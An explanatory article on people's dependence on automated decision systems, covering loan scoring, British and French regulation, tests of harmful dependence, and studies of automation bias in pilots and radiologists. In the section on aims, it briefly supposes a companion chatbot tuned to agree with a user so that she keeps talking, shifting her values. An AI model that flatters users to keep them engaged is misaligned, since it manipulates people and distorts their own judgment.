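# Human dependence on automated decisions, and the laws, labels and certificates meant to limit it

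## What automated decisions are and who depends on them

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes or largely determines. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to screen job applications, government agencies to check benefit claims, and hospitals to sort arriving patients by urgency. People also use them for personal choices, such as letting an app pick their route to work or a chatbot pick their insurance policy.

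The software can be quite simple. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) notes in *What is ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making, that a system can fall under the British rules without using any artificial intelligence (AI). The ICO was Britain's data protection regulator until 30 September 2026, when a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions, as DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

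### One loan application, four ways to decide it

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €10,000. The bank could handle her application in at least four ways, and much of the field's vocabulary describes the differences between them.

The oldest way to automate a decision is with a fixed rule. A manager decides that nobody with a monthly income below €1,500 gets a loan, a programmer turns this into code, and the software compares two numbers. Regulators seem to differ on whether the software has decided anything. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO considers a business that chooses in advance which payment cards it accepts. In the ICO's view, a human made that decision and the system only applies it. But the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities wrote together,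 treat a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an automated decision, and that looks like a fixed rule too. The European reading is closer to ordinary usage, since nobody looks at the driver's case before the fine goes out. The card example does show, though, that whoever sets a fixed rule makes the choice long before the applicant turns up.

To produce a learned score, the bank instead gives a program its records of past loans, and the program searches them for combinations of features that went together with missed payments. One technique, the decision tree, repeatedly splits past borrowers by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they rented or had changed jobs within the year, until only small groups remain. If 80 of the 1,000 past borrowers in the applicant's group failed to repay, her predicted risk is 8%, and if the bank's cut-off is 5%, she gets no loan. People chose the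 records, the outcome to predict and the cut-off, but nobody at the bank wrote a rule against renters with new jobs.

EPFL IRGC's *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* (2018), a report on a workshop held by a Swiss risk-governance centre, focuses on this move from "programmed" to "learned" systems. In one of its examples of how a score can mislead, a model learns that pneumonia patients with asthma survive more often than others. The pattern is real, but it exists because hospitals treat these patients more aggressively, so it would be a terrible guide to who needs care. The renter with the new job may be a surgeon who has just moved to town, and even a sound score can misjudge such a person because it describes a group.

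In the third version, called decision support, the bank passes the score and a recommendation to a clerk who formally decides. The Article 29 Working Party used the example of an online loan to distinguish a person's decision based on a machine-produced profile from a solely automated decision. In a solely automated decision, an algorithm decides and the applicant gets the result without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human. EU law restricts such decisions when their effects are serious. Both cases could use the same software; the difference is what the clerk does. The ICO considers human involvement meaningful only if the person has the authority to change the outcome, understands the system, takes the relevant data into account and steps in before the decision takes effect. A clerk who approves every recommendation within seconds is rubber-stamping them and contributes little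 beyond a signature.

Finally, the bank could leave the whole case to an AI agent, a system that carries out a chain of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The agent would request payslips, query the credit register, calculate the risk, set the interest rate, send the contract and answer the complaint. Each step involves a small decision, and there is no obvious point for a clerk to review the case. It is also harder to establish who is responsible. An ordinary scoring system involves a provider (in EU law, the organisation that develops or markets an AI system) and a deployer (the organisation that uses it, here the bank), but an agent may also use the services of several other firms. The British regulator, the ICO, has been asking agent firms who then counts as the controller, the organisation legally responsible for the use of personal data. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent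 firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the replies will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

How common automated decisions are depends on which of these versions one counts. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) gives survey figures for 2024. Only 1% of British businesses that handle digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making, and 10% of the large ones did. In finance, 75% of firms used AI and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decisions, but only 2% of those automated uses ran fully autonomously. These figures are hard to reconcile if "automated" means "without a human". The ICO partly attributes this to many organisations classifying their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that people still play some part in most of these systems. The ICO may be right, but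 what a firm calls its software is poor evidence of how its staff use the output, so the 1% is best read as a minimum. Among British adults, 91% have concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement.

### Three people who may depend on the machine

Reliance means acting on a machine's output. It becomes dependence when a person or institution can no longer stop without serious loss. A bank that consults a score is relying on it, and becomes dependent once it has dismissed its loan officers. Individuals can come to depend on the machine from three different positions.

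When a lender uses software to decide on a loan, the applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. She did not choose the software and usually cannot inspect it, but she depends on it because she needs the money. She needs a correct result, a reason for it, and someone to turn to if it is wrong.

The clerk is the reviewer, who checks, approves or overrides the machine's output. Demiaux and Si Abdallah (2017), in *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?*, a report for the French data protection authority CNIL, give the example of a doctor. French law reserves diagnosis to doctors, so a diagnostic system can only be an "aid". But if the system outperforms doctors, any doctor who chooses a different diagnosis takes a risk, and the machine in effect makes the decision. The law can still hold the doctor liable. Demiaux and Si Abdallah doubt that this would help much,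 because a doctor who is liable for a choice they didn't make may stop feeling responsible.

The third person asks a machine to make their own choices for them, such as which loan to take, which road to drive or what to cook. No organisation is judging them, and any single choice is usually trivial, but problems can arise when many people do this. Demiaux and Si Abdallah borrow an example from the American author Cathy O'Neil, who imagined a program that plans her children's meals. The program would be harmless in a few kitchens, but in millions it could push up the price of some foods and end the production of others. Navigation apps have a similar effect on traffic, where routes that suit individual drivers can together conflict with a city's policy.

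A rule written for one of these people may not help the other two. A right to have a person re-examine a refusal helps the applicant, but it gives the clerk more files to read and no protection against slowly losing the ability to judge them unaided. It doesn't help the man who asks a chatbot whether he should borrow at all, because nobody has refused him anything. Similarly, training clerks to question a score doesn't help an applicant whose bank employs no clerks.

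Legal thresholds exclude some automated decisions. The ICO counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant decision. It considers that a video service's viewing suggestions usually are not, but takes a stricter view of a game that profiles children to keep them playing. Data protection law also applies only where a system processes personal data. Demiaux and Si Abdallah point out that software setting the menus of every school canteen in a country might process none but would still affect what a generation eats.

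One person can hold two of these positions at once. If the applicant sent her own agent to find the bank, she depends on the bank's machine as a decision subject and on her agent as its user. The protections she has against the bank's machine do not extend to her own agent. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a study of online advertising, already covers agents that act for consumers.

### Regulation, labels and certificates

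Lawmakers, companies and standards bodies have three kinds of tools for protecting human agency, which is people's ability to form their own aims and act on them effectively.

Legislatures issue binding regulation, and regulators and courts interpret it. Its main readers are the organisations that build or use the systems, and their lawyers. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, limits solely automated decisions, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight, meaning that people must be able to monitor a system and correct, override or stop it. Breaches can lead to orders, lawsuits and fines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against the ride-hailing company Uber to the GDPR's article on automated decisions. But much of the protection consists of rights that individuals have to invoke themselves,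 and Demiaux and Si Abdallah observed that people find this hard when the other side controls both the data and the algorithm.

A label is a short public sign that tells users something about a system or service, such as a line on a bank's website saying that software scores every application. The company itself, a trade association or a public body can issue one. It is meant for customers, who may read it for only a few seconds. A company that breaches the terms of a voluntary label usually loses it, perhaps with some bad publicity, while a company that omits a label required by law breaks that law. In 2015, France's digital council, the Conseil national du numérique, proposed something close to a label, a rating agency for algorithms that would draw on an open network of contributors and let the public report bad practice.

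Certification is a formal statement, usually by a third party, that a system, an organisation or a person meets stated requirements. An auditor might test the bank's score against a written standard and certify that it treats comparable applicants alike. Professional buyers, insurers and regulators are more likely than the applicant to read the certificate. A holder that breaches the requirements can lose the certificate. This does little harm where certification is optional, but may prevent the holder from selling where the law makes certification a condition of sale.

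### The French debate of 2017

In the 1970s the Tricot Commission, whose work led to France's 1978 data protection law, warned against trusting computers too much. The law barred machines from making certain serious decisions alone, and Demiaux and Si Abdallah give the examples of court rulings and granting credit. In 1981 CNIL rejected GAMIN, a health ministry project to detect children at psychosocial risk, even though the ministry had offered guarantees of real human involvement.

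The loan applicant's position has weakened since. After a 2004 amendment, a French bank could refuse an applicant based on a score and have a person re-examine the case only if the applicant asked. Demiaux and Si Abdallah call this a "drift" in what society tolerates, though not as a criticism, and wonder whether CNIL would still reject GAMIN today.

A 2016 law gave CNIL the task of leading a public reflection on the ethics of digital technology. CNIL's *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017) reports that around 3,000 people took part in 45 events organised by 60 partners. CNIL also brought 37 citizens together in Montpellier for a day. Of these, 95% wanted humans to keep control over the development of algorithms, and 84% favoured an independent body that would test algorithms as medicines are tested before sale. The share who saw algorithms as mostly a source of error rose from 23%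 to 32% during the day, but in a panel this small that is about three people. The large majorities are more informative than this shift, though they come from volunteers who cared enough to apply.

The debate kept returning to Admission Post-Bac (APB), the software that assigned French school leavers to university places. APB followed fixed rules, and for some oversubscribed courses it used a lottery. The public was angry at the algorithm, but Demiaux and Si Abdallah argue that the lottery was a political choice and that the alternatives were to select students or pay for more places. When officials later examined the code, they found that the developers had recorded which instruction from the administration lay behind each change, so responsibility could be traced, though not by the public.

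CNIL drew two founding principles from the debate. The first is *loyauté*, which its English texts translate as fairness or loyalty. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, had proposed in 2014 that online platforms should rank content in good faith and not divert the service to ends unrelated to their users' interests. CNIL extended the idea to all algorithms and to the interests of citizens and communities. A medical system, for example, should not give undue weight to filling hospital beds. Demiaux and Si Abdallah concede that good faith achieves less when a machine-learning system discriminates without its designers' knowledge.

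The second principle, vigilance, is partly a response to that. Everyone from designer to end user should question the system regularly and methodically, because learned systems behave unpredictably, long chains of people dilute responsibility, and people trust machines too readily. Demiaux and Si Abdallah also suggest that human intervention need not mean a person reviewing every decision. People could instead periodically examine a system's settings and its effects across whole series of decisions. The ICO's 2026 draft is stricter about what counts as meaningful involvement, and rules out ad hoc spot checks because some decisions would then escape review. The French suggestion is cheaper and may be better at catching patterns of error, but it does little for an individual applicant whose case nobody reviewed.

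CNIL made six recommendations:

1. Train everyone in the chain in ethics, including citizens. For professionals in some sectors this could lead to a "permit" to use algorithms and AI.
2. Make systems understandable, and give people a team they can actually reach.
3. Design systems for human freedom, for instance by letting APB's users try out different choices before submitting their final list.
4. Set up a national platform for auditing algorithms.
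5. Fund research on ethical AI.
6. Strengthen the ethics function inside companies.

The fourth is the most concrete. Other French regulators could not audit software themselves and had begun asking CNIL for help, so Demiaux and Si Abdallah wanted the state to pool its experts. Auditors can check a system's past results, or send it fictitious applications that differ in one respect and compare the answers, without having to read millions of lines of code. The work could go to a public corps of experts or to private firms that the state approved against a common standard, and companies that went beyond their legal duties could earn a label. CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists PANAME, an auditing partnership on the confidentiality of AI models. That is a much narrower brief than the checks for legality, discrimination and loyalty proposed for the 2017 platform.

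## When dependence on a machine is harmful

### Reliance, overreliance and dependence

A clerk who approves a loan because the applicant's score is high is relying on the score, whether or not the score is right and whether or not she has read the file.

Overreliance means acting on a wrong output when one could have noticed the error. Suppose the clerk receives 100 recommendations and follows them all. Ninety are correct. Of the ten wrong ones, four contradict a payslip in the file and six contradict nothing she could have seen. She has relied on the machine 100 times and overrelied on it four times. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) uses the word more loosely, for adopting any incorrect recommendation. The narrower definition is more useful for deciding what to change, since training the clerk might prevent four of the errors but only a better system could prevent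 the other six. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting a correct output.

A person depends on a machine if they would struggle without it. An accountant who would miss every deadline without her spreadsheet depends on it, even if every figure she takes from it is correct. A tourist who follows an app to a restaurant, past a notice saying the restaurant has closed, overrelies on the app but could easily manage without it.

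*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who do worse after losing a tool may simply be missing something useful. Their dependence does not by itself show that the tool has harmed them. An accountant who has used spreadsheets for years would be slower on paper even if her arithmetic were as good as ever. To show that the spreadsheets had changed her, one would have to compare her with a similar accountant who had spent those years working differently.

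### Four tests of harm

Most philosophical accounts of personal autonomy include some form of self-government. Buijsman and colleagues divide it into competence and authenticity. Competence covers the abilities a person needs to act on reasons, such as memory, planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that the values behind an action are the person's own and do not result from distortion or illegitimate influence. Autonomy can vary by domain, so a doctor could lose some of it in reading scans and keep it everywhere else.

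These ideas suggest at least four tests for whether relying or depending on a machine is harmful:

1. The accuracy test: it is harmful if the person's reliance does not track the machine's accuracy.
2. The exit test: it is harmful if the person can no longer do without the machine.
3. The correction test: it is harmful if the person can no longer contest or correct the machine.
4. The aims test: it is harmful if the machine comes to set the person's aims.

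A rough score for the accuracy test is the share of right outputs that a person follows minus the share of wrong outputs that they follow. The clerk who approved everything followed 100% of both, so she scores zero. If she had caught the four visible errors, she would have followed 100% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones, for a score of 40 points. A shopkeeper who accepts every total on his pocket calculator also scores zero, but this isn't worrying because the calculator is practically never wrong. A low score matters only to the extent that the machine makes mistakes and those mistakes cause harm.

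The tests give quite different answers for five familiar cases:

| Case | Does reliance track accuracy? | Can the person do without it? | Can the person contest or correct it? | Does the person keep their own aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Barely, but it rarely errs | Many people only slowly | Yes, by redoing the sum | Yes |
| Satellite navigation | Partly, since road signs expose some errors | Varies with the driver and the place | Yes, by taking another road | Mostly |
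| Autopilot | Yes, if the warnings work | The pilot has to be able to | Yes, if the pilot knows how | Yes |
| Credit score | The bank can check, the applicant can't | Often neither can | The applicant only through the bank | Mostly |
| Chatbot asked about a marriage | There is little accuracy to track | Usually, at first | One can argue with it but not check it | Doubtful |

The calculator is a problem for the exit test, under which dependence on something is harmful if people can't do without it. Buijsman and colleagues call the calculator's effect on mental arithmetic one of the best-known examples of deskilling, yet few people would consider it a serious harm. Dependence on spectacles would also be harmful under this test.

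Satellite navigation suggests how to repair the test. A tourist who can't find his hotel because his phone is dead is inconvenienced, but an ambulance driver whose navigation fails may arrive too late. Both have lost the same ability, so whether the loss matters must depend on how likely the machine is to fail and what the person then has to do. The aims test is a minor worry here because the driver picks the destination, although an app's default to the fastest route does, to a small extent, put speed ahead of scenery.

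The exit test is right for pilots, since taking over is part of their job. Passing the accuracy and correction tests takes a lot of work by other people. Buijsman and colleagues compare tools by how easily the user can tell when they fail. Anyone can see when a shovel is broken. Radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing will spoil an MRI scan, and pilots memorise what to do when particular warning lights come on. In the Boeing 737 Max accidents, which involved flight automation other than the autopilot, the pilots did not know what was failing or how to correct it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that most AI systems are more like that case than like an ordinary cockpit. Their users get few warnings, and the confidence scores that might serve as warnings can be high for wildly wrong outputs. Users who get no warning carry on comfortably, without the doubt that would make them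 check.

The credit score differs from the other cases because it may harm someone who never relied on it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) uses "algorithmic internalities" for harms to people who had some say in using the algorithm and "algorithmic externalities" for harms to people who had none. The bank can pass the accuracy test with a score that predicts defaults well on average but still misjudges some people. The correction test matters most for someone like the surgeon who has just moved to town, whom the score wrongly rates as risky because she rents and has a new job.

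A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her marriage seems to do well on the exit and correction tests. She can argue with it, ignore it or close the window. The accuracy test barely applies, because she will never see how the other choice would have turned out. It is still worrying if she talks to it every evening for months and comes to care about different things, and only the aims test covers that. She may also gradually start to fail the exit test. Buijsman and colleagues cite research by Ma and colleagues in which some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported depending on it so much that they could no longer go for a walk without it.

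None of the four tests is sufficient alone. The exit test is too broad unless it accounts for the person's role, and the accuracy test doesn't apply to questions without a checkable answer. The correction test is insufficient because people who have the power to correct a machine can still do so badly.

### The case for depending on machines

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book that compared two ways of using information about a person to predict what they will do. In the clinical method an expert judges the facts, while the statistical method puts them into a fixed formula, such as a sum of weighted scores. Researchers can then check both sets of predictions against who relapsed, reoffended or failed their course. Meehl found about 20 such comparisons, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the experts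 or better.

Later research mostly agreed. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons in 2000 and found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In many of the remaining studies the two were about equal, but a formula is much cheaper than an expert. The experts' level of experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when they had information from a clinical interview, which might have been expected to help them.

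A formula gives the same weights to the same facts every time, whereas people get tired and are swayed by vivid details. But a formula can't account for a relevant fact that nobody thought to include. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of an equation that predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the equation. However, this justifies overruling a formula only if people can tell real exceptions from imagined ones.

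The evidence is mixed on whether human involvement makes automated decisions more accurate. Dowding and Taylor cite an experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a machine-learning system detected deceptive statements more accurately than people did, and letting people overrule it reduced its accuracy. They also cite Hekler and colleagues, who found that an image classifier was more accurate than dermatologists at classifying suspected skin cancers, and that combining the two was more accurate than either alone. The accuracy test and the correction test can therefore conflict. A lie detector that nobody can overrule would make fewer mistakes, but someone it wrongly classified as lying would have no way to get the mistake corrected.

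Checking a machine's work also makes sense only up to a point. Dowding and Taylor approach delegation through principal–agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) who knows more about it. A car owner who wanted to watch every step of a repair might as well do it themselves. Similarly, if people had to understand each of a machine's steps to correct it, that would defeat the purpose of having the machine. Dowding and Taylor conclude that people need institutions, such as trusted auditors, to help them choose which machines to rely on.

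One argument for delegation is based on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen, who judged social arrangements by what they actually enable people to do. Medication and assistive technology can give a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) educational opportunities that the same classroom otherwise would not. The student may depend heavily on this support and be freer as a result. Algorithms could similarly help people choose. A catalogue of 10,000 films offers more options than anyone can compare, so people pick almost at random. A system that narrows it to ten might let them compare the films and choose one they want.

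Dependence on a machine could also help people become who they want to be. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another episode, from higher-order desires about which desires to act on. Someone who wishes they watched more classic films could set their streaming service to favour them, and an aspiring gourmet could do the same with recipes. They would choose the preference once and let the machine apply it every evening, when their willpower is weaker. They would give up some autonomy over individual evenings but gain some over the kind of viewer or cook they become.

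I find no gap in this argument for tasks like arithmetic.

The research since Meehl compares only predictions that someone could later check, such as those about loan defaults and relapses. It doesn't cover judgments such as whether a marriage was worth saving.

### Losing arithmetic and losing one's aims

Buijsman and colleagues accept much of the case for delegation. They think a programmer who can no longer write some code unaided may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with an AI assistant. But they consider losing control over one's decisions and values much worse than losing the ability to do mental arithmetic.

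Forgetting long division seems different from harmful dependence because the person can still judge whether the calculator serves her purposes. If a machine has changed her purposes, she will judge it by standards it helped to produce, and may well be satisfied. The argument that delegation serves a person's higher aims depends on those aims staying the same, or at least changing for reasons the person would accept.

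Frankfurt's distinction doesn't settle which changes are acceptable, because months of conversation could alter higher-order desires as well. The philosopher John Christman instead asks whether a person would disown a value on learning how they came to hold it. Suppose the woman with the troubled marriage learned that the company had tuned its chatbot to agree with users because agreement kept them talking. She might then distrust her new conviction that her husband was to blame for everything. Dowding and Taylor attribute the divergence from users' interests to commercial design choices or unintended bias, not to hidden motives in the software.

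One objection to the aims test is that people have always taken their values from outside, from parents, novels and friends. Through recommendations, the viewer who asked for classic films may discover a passion for 1940s thrillers that she would never have developed alone, and she would probably be glad to learn how her aims had changed. On Christman's account this is harmless, so the aims test should apply only to changes that the person would reject if they understood them. This improves the test but makes it much harder to use, since neither the woman nor the viewer can easily see how the machine influenced her.

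Skills and values are also hard to separate. A loan officer who decides how much a short employment record should count is partly estimating risk and partly deciding what is fair to people who change jobs. If an automated score replaces her judgment, she may lose practice at both. Buijsman and colleagues propose protecting users' values with "choice frictions", obstacles deliberately built into the use of a system. A chatbot might ask the woman what she wants from her marriage before offering an opinion.

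### Governable dependence

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, computer scientists working mainly in Granada, propose a standard that allows useful delegation rather than seeking maximum independence. They call it governable dependence, meaning dependence that is observable, fits the person's role, and preserves or develops the capacities that people in that role still need.

Observing dependence on a machine requires comparing people with different histories of use, not just switching the machine off for a day. The comparison group also changes over time. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI dialogue corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. Right afterwards, these people's belief scores were about 37 points better than those of people who had a neutral AI conversation. Two months later the gap was about 21 points. They estimate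 that about 62% of the narrowing came from changes in the neutral group rather than from the correction wearing off. Relying on a single measure can also be misleading. In another of the studies, medical trainees became slightly more accurate on some cases but copied the machine's systematic error on others.

A person's dependence on a machine should fit what their role requires when the machine is wrong or absent. Some tasks can be handed over with little consequence, but people must keep the abilities they need to interpret the output, contest it, supervise the system, recover from a failure or take responsibility. A shopkeeper can forget long division, for example, while a pilot still has to know how to fly. A loan clerk could keep her formal place in the process while gradually losing the ability to do anything useful there.

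Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues state that their framework does not determine which capacities people should preserve, which is the hardest decision. A bank might think its clerks only need to be able to explain a score, while a regulator might want them to know how to assess a loan without one. Both could call the resulting dependence governable. Somebody also has to decide how much skill is enough and who pays for the practice.

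The standard's meaning is less clear in private life, where people have no job descriptions. The framework lists agency among the things that may change, but the four reanalysed studies measured diagnostic decisions, exam results and beliefs about psychology, and none was designed to test the framework. For now, governable dependence is a good way to make the exit and correction tests more precise, but it offers little help with the aims test.

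### How 272 experts rated the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

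The definitions came from a taxonomy, compiled by researchers at MIT and others, that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Two of its categories concern dependence:

- "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers users who anthropomorphise, trust or rely on AI systems in ways that lead to emotional or material dependence, or to inappropriate relationships or expectations. Examples of harm include someone exploiting that trust, or a person using AI inappropriately in a medical emergency.
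- "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. People may end up feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life, or "cognitively enfeebled".

These categories are much broader than the definitions above. The first combines overreliance with dependence, so it could include both the tourist at the closed restaurant and the Replika user who can't go for a walk alone. The second combines the exit, correction and aims tests. Readers therefore can't tell from an expert's rating which of these harms the expert had in mind.

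When all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, overreliance ranked eighth of 24. It ranked 20th by severity. Experts rated severity only in fields they said they knew, and 111 said they knew about overreliance and 127 about loss of agency. Loss of agency, the other dependence risk, was also not among the five most severe risks, which had mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

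Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even assuming cost-effective countermeasures, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing such harm within five years. Only five risks remained above 10%. Overreliance and loss of agency were not among them, so both were between roughly 5% and 10%. These figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

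In their written comments, the experts described very different harms. One cited lawyers who had submitted briefs with invented content, which could easily cost $10,000 in a single case. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could switch off. One expert mainly blamed users for the loss of agency, while another mainly blamed the developers of general-purpose AI.

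Saeri and colleagues suggest that overreliance may have ranked higher as a concern than by severity because people worry about risks outside their own field, or because the severity scale missed something. The scale gives some reason to favour the second explanation. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* reproduces the question, which asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, and describes those levels for ten kinds of harm. These kinds include deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not lost skill or autonomy. The closest is human and civil rights. An expert who expected half a profession to forget how to do its job would have had to express that as deaths, financial loss or rights violations to include it in the rating.

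## Following wrong advice: automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias, one of the main causes of overreliance, is the tendency to follow automated advice over contrary evidence, or to miss what a machine does not flag. A clerk who approves a loan although a payslip in the file contradicts the score may be showing this bias, or may be in a hurry. Researchers have found the same behaviour even in people who knew the machine made mistakes and had reliable information in front of them.

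### Two kinds of error in a simulated cockpit

Psychologists began studying the subject in the 1990s, when airlines were automating cockpits to reduce pilot error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, distinguished two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong automated instruction, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. They make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the machine didn't point it out. If the bank's software marks suspicious payslips but misses a forged one, the clerk who therefore doesn't look at it makes an error of omission.

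In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever they passed certain points on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong or miss things, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

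Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors.

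Even so, the aided students did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students, because they caught more of the events that the aid handled properly, though the aid also introduced a new kind of error. It did not improve their joystick control or make the task feel easier, so they don't seem to have put any attention it saved to good use.

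### Why people check good machines less

Checking a machine's recommendations takes time, and it reveals fewer errors as the machine improves. Suppose a clerk can fully check a loan file in three minutes, and the check always reveals any error. If one recommendation in five is wrong, she finds an error every 15 minutes on average. If one in 100 is wrong, she finds one every five hours, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, she finds one every 50 hours, which is more than a working week. Checking less is a sensible response, but she can't tell in advance which files contain errors, so she will skip some of those too.

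Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on overreliance in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained it mainly in terms of attention. People monitor a machine poorly mainly when they have several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete for their attention. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequences, so people learn that it is safe and do it more often. A visible failure interrupts this for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey found the pattern in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions did not prevent it.

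People can make errors of commission even when they check. Some see the contrary evidence and discount it, and others look straight at it without taking it in. A reminder to check the payslip would do little for either group. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights in 1998 and found that, when explaining their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A reviewer's sincere statement that she checked the file is therefore weak evidence that she did.

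### Radiologists and physicians

Many of the recent experiments come from medicine, partly because a later biopsy or an expert panel can establish the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

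| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Some of these errors may not be due to the machine. The comparison is between images with right and wrong suggestions, rather than between reading with and without help. BI-RADS also has several grades, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong grade.

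In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had missed 14 of the cancers. On these, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, a large increase in errors of omission for such experienced readers. Eye tracking showed that they also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these images when using the AI.

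However, on healthy cases where the system raised a false alarm, the readers did better with it than without, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Perhaps they were less inclined to suspect cancer in the second round, which would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. Since everyone read unaided first, the design can't rule this out, so some of the fall from 71% to 39% may have had little to do with the missing prompts.

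Resistance to false alarms may depend more on experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) covers nine readers of brain scans, again with and without AI. When the system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the system. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. The groups are tiny, but the contrast with Taib's readers makes some sense, because an expert can check a marked spot and dismiss a false alarm in seconds but has no mark to check when the system misses something.

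Language models add a further difficulty because their advice comes as a fluent argument. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with ChatGPT recommendations that they could consult or ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

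*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert. So part of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary willingness to take advice when unsure. But a program's error can affect far more patients than a colleague's, because the program can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

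### When a reviewer improves the result

A simple model shows how good a reviewer has to be. Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and let p be the probability that the machine's recommendation is right. The reviewer accepts a right recommendation with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, so the accuracy of the machine and reviewer together is

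p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

The machine alone would score p. The reviewer therefore helps only if

(1 − p)(1 − b) > p(1 − a).

The left side is the share of all cases in which she corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which she overrides a correct recommendation.

Suppose the machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the clerk accepts 95% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. She corrects 20 of the 100 errors but rejects 45 right recommendations, which leaves the bank with 875 right decisions, 25 fewer than the machine would have made alone. A clerk who accepts 98% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones corrects 70 errors and rejects 18 right recommendations, for a total of 952 right decisions.

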